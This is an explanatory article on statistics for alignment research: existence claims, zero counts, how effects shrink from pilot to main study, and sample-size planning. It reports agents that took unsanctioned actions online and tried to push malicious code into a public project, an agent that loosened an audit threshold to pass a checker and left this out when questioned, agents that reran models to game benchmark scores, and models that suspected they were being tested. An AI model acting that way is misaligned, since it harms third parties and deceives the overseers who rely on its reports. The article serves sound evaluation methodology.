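The winner's curse distorts estimates of how much an intervention changes a rate, but many alignment results don't estimate a rate. Instead, researchers report that a model did something alarming in one run, or that they looked for a behaviour and never saw it. A small sample only slightly weakens the claim that a behaviour happened, but it weakens the claim that it doesn't happen much more. People often get this backwards, dismissing a single case because the study was small but feeling reassured when a small study finds none.

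### What one occurrence proves

One genuine occurrence disproves the claim that a model never does something, no matter how many runs it took to find. Mathematicians call this an existence proof because it shows that something is possible by giving an example.

In the constructed pilot, the agent took a forbidden action in 2 of the 15 trajectories with the safety instruction, so the instruction does not always prevent such actions. This conclusion does not require a confidence interval, a placebo or the assumption that the runs are independent. A developer who needs the agent never to take a forbidden action can therefore conclude that the instruction is not enough on its own.

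A single occurrence is poor evidence of how often a behaviour occurs, though. If the agent had misbehaved in one of the 45 trajectories, the Wilson interval would run from 0.4% to 12%, a thirtyfold range. A single occurrence also can't show what caused the behaviour or how likely it is under other conditions.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI concluded that the behaviour was possible, but could not yet say how likely it was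 in other contexts.

That caution is right, because the overall rate of 10 in 122 (8%) is not the rate for any single model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

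The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look as if it had no permitted solution. That fault cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### What the replays added

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated replays to look for the cause. They restarted the most serious run 225 times for each of ten models, using a summary of the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. During the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model.

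Correcting the mistake was not enough to stop the attack. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or implying that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of them, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they describe their evidence as indirect.

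These replays all start at that moment, so they cannot show how often a fresh run would reach it. To test whether the behaviour was specific to one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
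| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

The incident was clearly not a freak event. But the figure for Mythos 5 was 60% in the new scenarios and 21% in the original evaluation, which counted a broader set of actions. Each new scenario began with a history of failed attempts at the task, which probably made the model more likely to overstep. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

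### Checking that it really happened

An existence claim depends on one trajectory, so someone has to read that trajectory. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless trajectories has a 36% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 45 harmless ones.

Even a careful reader may find the evidence mixed. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a contest that paid for examples of AI agents misbehaving. In one winning entry, an agent had to run a financial audit and produce a report that passed an automatic checker. A bug in the audit script made it report zero anomalies, and the checker rejected the report for flagging too few. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000, changed the reported total to five by hand, and later fixed the bug. It never restored the threshold, and when questioned, it did not mention lowering it.

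Fixing the bug was useful. The total of five also matched the list of flagged transactions, but only two of the five would have been on that list under the original threshold. A grader's label of "misbehaviour" would leave out all of this, so anyone making an existence claim should publish the transcript and explain their reading of it.

Researchers should also report how many attempts they made. The contest received 295 submissions and gave prizes to nine, and entrants could refine a scenario until it worked. The winning examples are still real, but nobody can infer a rate from them because they came from this kind of search. Turtayev and colleagues did not try variations of the prompts, so it is unclear in which examples the behaviour would still appear if the wording changed slightly.

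The last thing to check is how strongly the scenario encouraged the behaviour. In the audit example, the checker told the agent that it had flagged too few anomalies, which gave the agent a direct incentive to flag more. The example shows that an agent can loosen a definition under that pressure, but not that it would do so unprompted, so an accurate claim has to state the pressure as a condition.

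### Zero occurrences and the rule of three

Suppose the graders in the constructed pilot also checked whether the agent ever switched off its activity log, and found no case in 45 trajectories. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

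Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 45 runs it gives 6.7%, and the exact limit is 6.4%. The limit is one-sided because, with zero cases, we only need to estimate how high the rate could be.

| Runs without a case | Upper limit for the true rate | Chance of missing a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% rate |
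|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 86% | 99% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 64% | 96% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 5% |

A pilot of 45 runs will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a single case, and even a rate that low may not be reassuring. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day and switches off its log in 0.1% of them does so ten times a day.

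The upper limits are higher for single scenarios, which have fewer runs. The agent never overstepped in the nine runs of the constructed pilot's email scenario, but the true rate there could still be as high as 28%. Only three of those runs had no added text, and for runs like those the rate could be as high as 63%.

A count of zero is also weaker evidence when the runs are correlated. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 1%. But these were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, so the effective sample size could be as low as 100, which would raise the limit to 3%.

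### What a zero can hide

The rule of three applies only to runs in which the behaviour could have occurred. The agent took a forbidden action in only 13 trajectories, so if the graders had looked for lies about forbidden actions, only those 13 would have counted. Finding no lies in them would be consistent with a rate of up to 21% among such trajectories, not 6.4%.

The graders also have to notice the behaviour. If they catch only half the cases, the limit for 45 runs doubles to about 13%. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates both problems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. A wider scan of about 481 million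 transcripts found no others of similar severity. But four in 481 million would be misleading as a rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to pass the first stage of the scan.

A model may also fail to do something because it can't. GPT-5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of 500 runs, but the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. It might well behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the same model frequently continued the attack in replays of the original incident, though they counted preparation as continuing.

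The case for Opus 5.5 is stronger, because it also never continued the attack in its 225 replays, and it mostly cited harm or the limits of its task when it held back. But recent Anthropic models often suspected a test of alignment, while Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. AISI gave a similar warning when two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests. More runs without the behaviour would lower the upper limit on its rate, but only for situations that the model is equally likely to take for tests.

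### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

When a behaviour never appears in a pilot, researchers can learn more by measuring its probability on each prompt than by counting cases. A prompt that gets a harmless reply may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each of several hundred prompts, takes the ten highest values, and extrapolates from them to the highest value among many more prompts.

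The extrapolation assumes a power law. If p is the highest probability of the behaviour expected among a given number of prompts, each tenfold increase in that number multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. This means −ln p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, p is about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000. In this example, a test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour.

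Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A tenfold error is large, but a zero count alone would not have shown which prompts were closest to failing.

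The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. It will fail if users think of new kinds of request, or if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The forecast also depends on just ten values, so a few unusual prompts can change it. The constructed pilot is too small for this method. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a specific text directly from the model. A team testing an agent would usually have to estimate the probability of misbehaviour from many runs, because an agent can misbehave in many ways over many steps.

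### When a trial finds no significant difference

A non-significant difference between two arms does not show that there is no effect, just as a zero count does not show that the rate is zero. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

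Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

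The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, because only nine people completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helps. In the cell-culture task, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

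Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but gave a modest benefit. The modest benefit is a fair reading of the estimates, but the claim of no substantial increase is harder to defend because both intervals include more than a doubling.

To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect they could ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit here were a 50% increase, neither interval would lie entirely below it. Without this standard, a developer who only has to report "no significant difference" in danger has an incentive to run a smaller study, which makes that result more likely.

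Hong and colleagues say that the tasks proved much harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested, and that estimating a realistic base rate may require larger pilots. Ten people would be too few, because a pilot of that size would produce at most one success 86% of the time if the true completion rate were 6.6%, and 41% of the time even if it were the planned 18.8%.

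## What has happened when larger studies followed small ones?

Fewer novices finished their laboratory tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected after pilot testing. One case like this shows that a pilot can mislead, but not how often or by how much. Medical researchers have measured this by collecting pairs of studies, each with a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar treatment. Two of these collections cover programmes to change people's behaviour, such as exercise lessons for children or help with giving up smoking.

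### Childhood obesity programmes

*Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases* (Beets, Weaver and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 larger trials on childhood obesity with the pilots that came before them. The studies measured different things, from body weight to minutes of exercise, so Beets and colleagues converted every result to a *standardised mean difference*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For example, if children's daily step counts have a standard deviation of 3,000, a programme that adds 1,500 steps a day has a standardised mean difference of 0.5.

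Beets and colleagues defined nine features that could make a pilot's results hard to repeat on a larger scale, and called them "risk of generalizability biases". For example, a researcher trained in physical education ran one pilot programme in schools, but ordinary classroom teachers ran it in the larger trial. Four of the nine features were associated with a clear drop in the effect from pilot to larger trial when the larger trial lacked them.

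| Feature of the pilot | Pairs with the feature | Change in the effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert people delivered the programme | 19 | −0.33 | −0.56 to −0.09 |
| The programme was shorter | 15 | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.19 |
| Staff had more support in delivering it | 13 | −0.35 | −0.64 to −0.05 |
| The measurements were less reliable | 4 | −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.09 |

When experts delivered the programme in both the small study and the larger one, the effect hardly changed (−0.02, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.21). When staff had extra support in both, the effect fell by 0.13, and the interval included zero.

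Beets and colleagues analysed each feature separately, but a pilot could have several, so adding up the four drops would count some losses more than once. Pilots funded by major public health agencies had these features about as often as pilots with smaller sources of funding.

### Other health programmes

In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise for programmes on tobacco, alcohol, violence between people, and sexually transmitted infections. They found 69 pairs, 47 of which had enough reported data for the main analysis. They again analysed each feature separately, so the shares in the table are ranges.

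| Where the feature was present | Average change in the effect | Share of the pilot's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| In neither study | −0.24 | 33% to 49% |
| In the pilot only | −0.38 | −24% to 70% |
| In both studies | −0.19 | 26% to 104% |

A negative share means that the effect changed direction.

The first row matters most for anyone reading a pilot because, even without the feature in question, larger trials found only a third to a half of the pilot's effect. Removing the feature went with an extra loss of 0.14, which von Klinggraeff and colleagues call small. They may have underestimated it, because some pilots probably had unreported features. A pair without one feature may also have had another.

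Multiplying the logarithm of the constructed pilot's odds ratio by √3/π (about 0.55), a standard conversion, gives a standardised mean difference of 0.81. If the loss were similar and the main study kept 33% to 49% of that, the safety instruction would lower misbehaviour from 40% to between 25% and 29%, a reduction of 11 to 15 points instead of the pilot's 27. This range lies between the two shrunken estimates calculated earlier, 8 points with the sceptical prior and 18 with the distribution from medical trials. Effects on agents may shrink more or less than those of health programmes, so the calculation is only an illustration.

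### Why the effects shrank

The winner's curse alone could produce losses of this size. In the earlier example, teams apply for a grant only after a promising pilot. Even with the same intervention and tests, accurate main studies would then find 65% of the pilot effect if the true reduction is 20 points, and 19% if it is 5 points. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues accept that selective reporting of pilots may explain part of the drop they found.

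In both reviews, the effect held up when experts or the research team delivered the programme in both the pilot and the larger trial. This is hard to explain by selection alone. If effects shrank only because lucky pilots lead to larger trials, they should have shrunk as much in these pairs as in the others. But few pairs support this finding. Beets and colleagues had only eight, and their interval for those pairs would allow a drop of up to 0.24.

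Programmes also change between the pilot and the trial. For *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials* (2022), von Klinggraeff, Dugger and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers who had published both a pilot and a larger trial on childhood obesity. One had added more teaching practice after the pilot. Another had limited the larger trial to children prone to overweight, because the programme had seemed to work better for them. Such changes can raise or lower the effect, and comparing the two results cannot separate their influence from that of other causes.

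Most of the interviewed researchers agreed that pilot results tend to be exaggerated. They attributed this to close supervision by the research team, subjective measures and unusually motivated participants. One called the participants in a pilot "the cream of the crop" and noted that these people have already taken part by the time the larger study starts.

Some of the loss may come from the design of the pilots. Beets and colleagues required a comparison group in the larger trials but not in the pilots. If a pilot only compares children before and after a programme, its estimate of the effect includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. The pilot and the larger trial also did not always measure the same outcome. A pilot might count steps and the larger trial minutes of activity, and the review treated both as measures of exercise.

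The pairs also leave out every pilot that was not followed by a larger trial. Beets and colleagues identified 741 articles on pilots but matched only 42 pilots to larger trials, though they probably missed some matches. The published pairs overstate the typical loss if disappointing pilots rarely lead to a trial, and understate it if researchers tend not to publish disappointing trials.

### Pilots with no main trial

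*Pilot randomized controlled trials in the orthopaedic surgery literature* (Desai, Desai and colleagues, 2018) found 49 pilots with an average of 43 patients each, which is close to the number of trajectories in the constructed pilot. Only five had a main trial, and one of those was still running. Desai and colleagues wrote to the pilots' authors, who gave three reasons for the missing trials: too little money, poor recruitment, and a belief that the pilot had already answered the question.

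Poor recruitment is a sensible reason to stop after a pilot, but a seemingly clear result from a few dozen patients is not, because no larger trial then checks the pilot's estimate. Desai and colleagues also suggest that, in recent years, some teams may have counted their pilot patients in the main trial instead of publishing a separate pilot, so those successful pilots would be missing from the count.

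The 24 obesity researchers had a much better record and followed 59% of their 148 pilots with a larger trial. But the interviewers had chosen them because each had done so at least once.

### The same weaknesses in tests of AI agents

Most of these features have a counterpart in a pilot with AI agents.

| In a health pilot | In a pilot with AI agents | In a larger study or in real use |
|---|---|---|
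| Experts deliver the programme | The inventor tunes the prompt by hand for the pilot's scenarios | Developers copy one fixed text into many products |
| Staff get extra support | Someone restarts stalled runs and repairs tool errors | The agent runs unattended |
| Participants are unusually willing | The inventor chooses the scenarios and tests one model | Other people write the scenarios, for several models |
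| The programme is short | Tasks take a few steps | Tasks take a hundred steps or more |
| Measurements are less reliable | A lenient grader knows which arm each run came from | Strict graders do not know the arm |
| The pilot leaves out the main outcome | The model answers questions about what it would do | The agent acts, using real tools |

The comparison with alignment research is weakest for delivery. A teacher may run a programme less well than its inventor, but anyone can copy a safety instruction exactly. The danger is that the inventor kept adjusting the wording until it worked for one model and five scenarios.

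The choice of scenarios can inflate an effect even when chance plays no part. Suppose the instruction prevents all misbehaviour in half of the situations an office agent meets and none in the other half. If the base rate is 40% in both halves, the instruction lowers misbehaviour by 20 points on average. But if its inventor takes four of the pilot's five scenarios from the half where it works, the pilot will show an average reduction of 32 points. The medical reviews contain little evidence on how common this is. Beets and colleagues found only three pairs of studies in which the pilot had an unrepresentative audience, and the effect did not clearly drop in the larger studies.

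Task length can change the result in either direction. Suppose an agent faces a temptation at every step and gives in 10% of the time without the instruction and 3% with it.

| Steps in the task | Misbehaviour without the instruction | Misbehaviour with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 14% | 27 points |
| 20 | 88% | 46% | 42 points |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The first row is close to the constructed pilot's result. The instruction works equally well at each step in all three rows, but in tasks of 100 steps it would hardly reduce the share of runs with a forbidden action. A team whose pilot used short tasks should therefore also report the rate per tempting step, which is easier to apply to longer tasks.

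### Individual cases in alignment research

In individual cases, researchers have later tested a small or narrow alignment result more widely, as Karim and Keon did with the prompt change.

Individual cases cannot show how often early results hold up, and many did not begin as pilots. The papers on the three further cases described here do not systematically count pilots and main studies in alignment research, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The medical method would be hard to copy because Beets and colleagues found their pairs of pilots and main studies by looking for studies that someone had called a pilot, and only one of these three cases includes studies with that label.

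### Training documents about well-behaved AI

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text (*pretraining*), then often from a smaller, better selection (*midtraining*), and finally from examples of how to respond to users (*post-training*). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model behaves better if the early text includes examples of AI systems behaving well. They trained models that were small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For one version, about 1% of the text in the first two stages consisted of artificial documents about AI systems that made the right choice in high-stakes situations.

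They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On the questions that had inspired the documents, the models chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the documents and 9% with them. On questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40% without and 6% with. The benefit remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

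With thousands of questions, chance in the choice of questions cannot explain gaps this wide. But the team had the resources to train each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training seeds. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues left open whether the effect would prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour or survive further post-training.

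A follow-up, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

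| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | The copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Seven tests in ordinary chat | The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five tests; each set did better on one of the other two |
| Tests of the model as an agent | Average scores did not differ significantly between the three copies |

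The documents about misbehaving AI served much the same purpose as the placebo in the constructed pilot. In the chat tests, both copies with extra documents scored at least as well as the copy without any. Since the bad examples worked about as well as the good ones, OpenAI suggests that the benefit may have come from reading about alignment at all. There was also a hint of this in the original study, where the model that had read about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model with no added documents.

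The follow-up changed several things at once, including model size, the number of documents and the type of post-training, so it cannot show why the gaps on the multiple-choice questions were smaller than before. But the same three copies took all the tests, so none of those changes explains why the effect appeared in the multiple-choice questions and not in the agent tests. The most likely explanation is that the questions closely resembled the documents. A team that wants a safer agent should therefore not rely on a pilot that only uses questions.

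OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they also used one training run per condition. Later evidence is mixed. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one study found that documents based on a written constitution improved behaviour in new agent tests, and that the benefit could last through reinforcement learning. Another found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure.

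### A safety instruction in two languages

In the case with labelled pilots, Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents under an authority figure who put increasing pressure on them. Some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect others. Fukui scored each run with an index of harmful group behaviour based on counts of certain words and markers. The index rises with sexual content and private monologue, and falls with protective speech.

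The first pilot had 22 runs, all in Japanese, with two for each of 11 proportions of instructed agents. It suggested four hypotheses, including that the effect would set in at a threshold. The main experiment had 150 runs and confirmed none of them.

The pilot could not have shown the main experiment's most striking result, which came from adding English. Compared with instructing none of the ten agents, instructing all of them lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (interval 0.06 to 1.92). Testing only in English would have given no reason to expect the increase in Japanese.

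The evidence for the reversal is weak, though. Each group had 15 runs, as in the constructed pilot, and with that number a difference has to reach about 0.73 to be statistically significant. The Japanese result barely passed that threshold, and it was also unexpected. The paper's abstract describes all four of its studies as preregistered, but the methods section says this one was exploratory.

Fukui later ran the same comparison on two other models, with ten runs per group. Negative numbers mean less harmful behaviour with the instruction.

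| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (main experiment) | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The English benefit was in the same direction as in the main experiment but only a third to two thirds as large, and for Qwen the interval included zero. The Japanese reversal did not recur. Both Japanese intervals included zero, and their upper ends, 0.37 and 0.68, were below the original 0.77.

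Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to Llama. In a study of Llama in 16 languages, eight languages, including Japanese, at first seemed to show the index rising with the instruction, or at least not falling. But when Fukui analysed those eight together across different proportions of instructed agents, the average rise was not distinguishable from zero.

A feasibility check can also give a result that the main runs don't reproduce, as happened in another of Fukui's pilots. Before testing the two new models, Fukui used three runs per condition to check whether the instruction increased protective speech by a factor of more than 1.2. One candidate failed and Fukui replaced it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B passed, but in the main runs their factors were between 0.74 and 1.17, below the threshold in both languages. Three runs per condition are too few for such a check, and keeping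 only the models that pass favours those with lucky results.

A measure can also stop working when the model changes. One of Fukui's scoring rules counted the Japanese word *minasan*, "everyone", as a reference to an individual, because it ends like a name with an honorific. GPT-4o-mini used the word often, and correcting the rule raised its ratio of group references to individual ones from 1.4 to 1,555.

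### Fixes found by automated researchers

Effects held up better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried about 150 methods on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents ranked the methods by their scores on several benchmarks.

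Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores is usually too high. In 26 of the project's 1,601 attempts, an agent tried to exploit this noise by running the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well the winning methods work, and further tests provide better evidence.

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.
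- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the selected methods kept their advantage. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of the original.
- In simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, on both the small and the larger models.

The conversations are the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues had not used them to choose anything. They had used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further.

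Several weaknesses found in health pilots were absent here. Each method was a computer program, so it did not depend on its inventor's skill or supervision. The agents also had to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each kind of misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues had them optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. However, the increase in scale was modest, since even the larger models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

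In a separate experiment, an AI agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. The improved version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent tested its new training data directly on the early version, not on a smaller model, so the experiment does not show that fixes found on small models work on large ones.

The fixes probably made the models worse at following precise instructions, but the study's check was too small to detect this. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, which they tested partly with 200 prompts containing precise instructions. Scores on these prompts fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so every method passed. But if the fixes had no effect on this ability and the ten results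 were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because they share the same prompts and only five base models, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo. In OpenAI's follow-up, much of the effect of the documents about misbehaving AI disappeared during that kind of training.

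## How should the next study be planned from a pilot?

Effects usually shrink between a pilot and a larger study, so a team that sizes the larger study for the effect in its pilot will often make it too small. The usual formula for comparing two rates, as Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues give it in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026), is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

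Here n is the number of independent runs in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates of misbehaviour without and with the intervention. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

For the constructed pilot's rates of 40% and 13%, the formula gives 40 runs per arm. If the instruction lowers misbehaviour from 40% to only 20%, which would still be a good result, a study of that size has just 52% power. To reach 80% power, the team needs about 80 runs per arm. If it runs each scenario three times and the design effect is 2, it needs about 160. Running 80 different scenarios once each would avoid this doubling.

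### Why the pilot's effect is a poor guide

The result of a single run can change the plan completely. The table holds the number of misbehaving runs without the instruction at six and varies the number with the instruction. The true misbehavior rates are 40% without the instruction and 20% with it.

| Misbehaved with the instruction | Share of pilots with this count | Calculated runs per arm | True power of the main study |
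|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 13% | 22 | 32% |
| 2 of 15 | 23% | 40 | 52% |
| 3 of 15 | 25% | 79 | 80% |
| 4 of 15 | 19% | 193 | 99% |
| 5 of 15 | 10% | 817 | above 99% |

One more misbehaving run in the instruction arm would have doubled the size of the planned study, and two more would have made it nearly five times as large.

Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, show that the calculated sample size is biased even when the pilot's estimate of the effect is not, because the sample size depends on one divided by the square of the effect. If the true effect is a reduction of 20 points, two pilots that find reductions of 10 and 30 points are right on average, but the first implies a study about four times too large and the second implies one less than half the right size. In simulations of typical political science experiments, the results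 of these calculations were so uncertain that Liu and Yamamoto doubt they are of practical use. Of 580 studies preregistered in 2024 that discussed their sample size, 84 had taken the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

Some medical researchers do the same. *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth* is the protocol for a pilot with 79 children per group. If the result passes two checks, the researchers plan to use the pilot's estimate as the effect size for the definitive trial. They regard a difference of 1.1 on an index of tooth decay as clinically significant and assume a standard deviation of 7.8. With 79 children per group, the standard error would be about 1.2, which is larger than that difference. The US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health lists this use among the most common misuses of pilots (*Pilot Studies*).

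### Follow-up bias

A team that calculates from its pilot that it needs 817 runs per arm will probably drop the project, whereas a team that calculates 40 will go ahead. If researchers run a main study only when the calculated size is feasible, they mostly follow up pilots that overestimated the effect, and then make the main studies too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this *follow-up bias*. It happens even if every pilot is published.

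The earlier example of teams that apply for a grant only after a good pilot shows how large the bias can be. A team goes ahead if its pilot has at least three fewer misbehaving runs with the instruction than without it, and it sizes the main study for 80% power to detect the pilot's effect. If the true misbehaviour rates are 40% without the instruction and 20% with it, these main studies have an average power of about 48%. The average would be about 64% if teams followed up every pilot that favoured the instruction, whatever the main study cost. So roughly half of the shortfall from 80% comes from noise in the pilots, and the rest comes from choosing which pilots to follow up.

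Under the same rule, researchers would abandon the project after 42% of pilots, even though the instruction halves misbehaviour. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) identifies both problems, abandoning worthwhile studies and running underpowered ones, as the two most likely outcomes when pilots guide power calculations.

The loss of power can be much larger. In an example from *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science*, the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, but a researcher plans for 1.34, the estimate from an earlier small study. The researcher calculates that 10 people per group will give 80% power, but the real power is 19%.

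One could plan for a smaller effect than the pilot's. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, describes "safeguard power", which plans for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the pilot's effect. For the constructed pilot, that is a reduction of about 14 points, which takes about 180 runs per arm to detect. But Lakens warns that a more cautious calculation is not necessarily more accurate. If the true reduction is 20 points, 180 runs per arm is more than twice as many as the team needs, and if it is 10, only half as many.

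### What to take from the pilot and what to decide

The biostatistician Kraemer advises researchers to take estimates only from a pilot's control group and add an effect large enough to matter clinically, according to Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018). *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for medical trials, also recommends a difference that patients, doctors or other interested groups consider realistic or important. A pilot can't supply that number, so a developer has to decide how much less misbehaviour would justify adding the instruction, given that it lengthens prompts and interrupts work.

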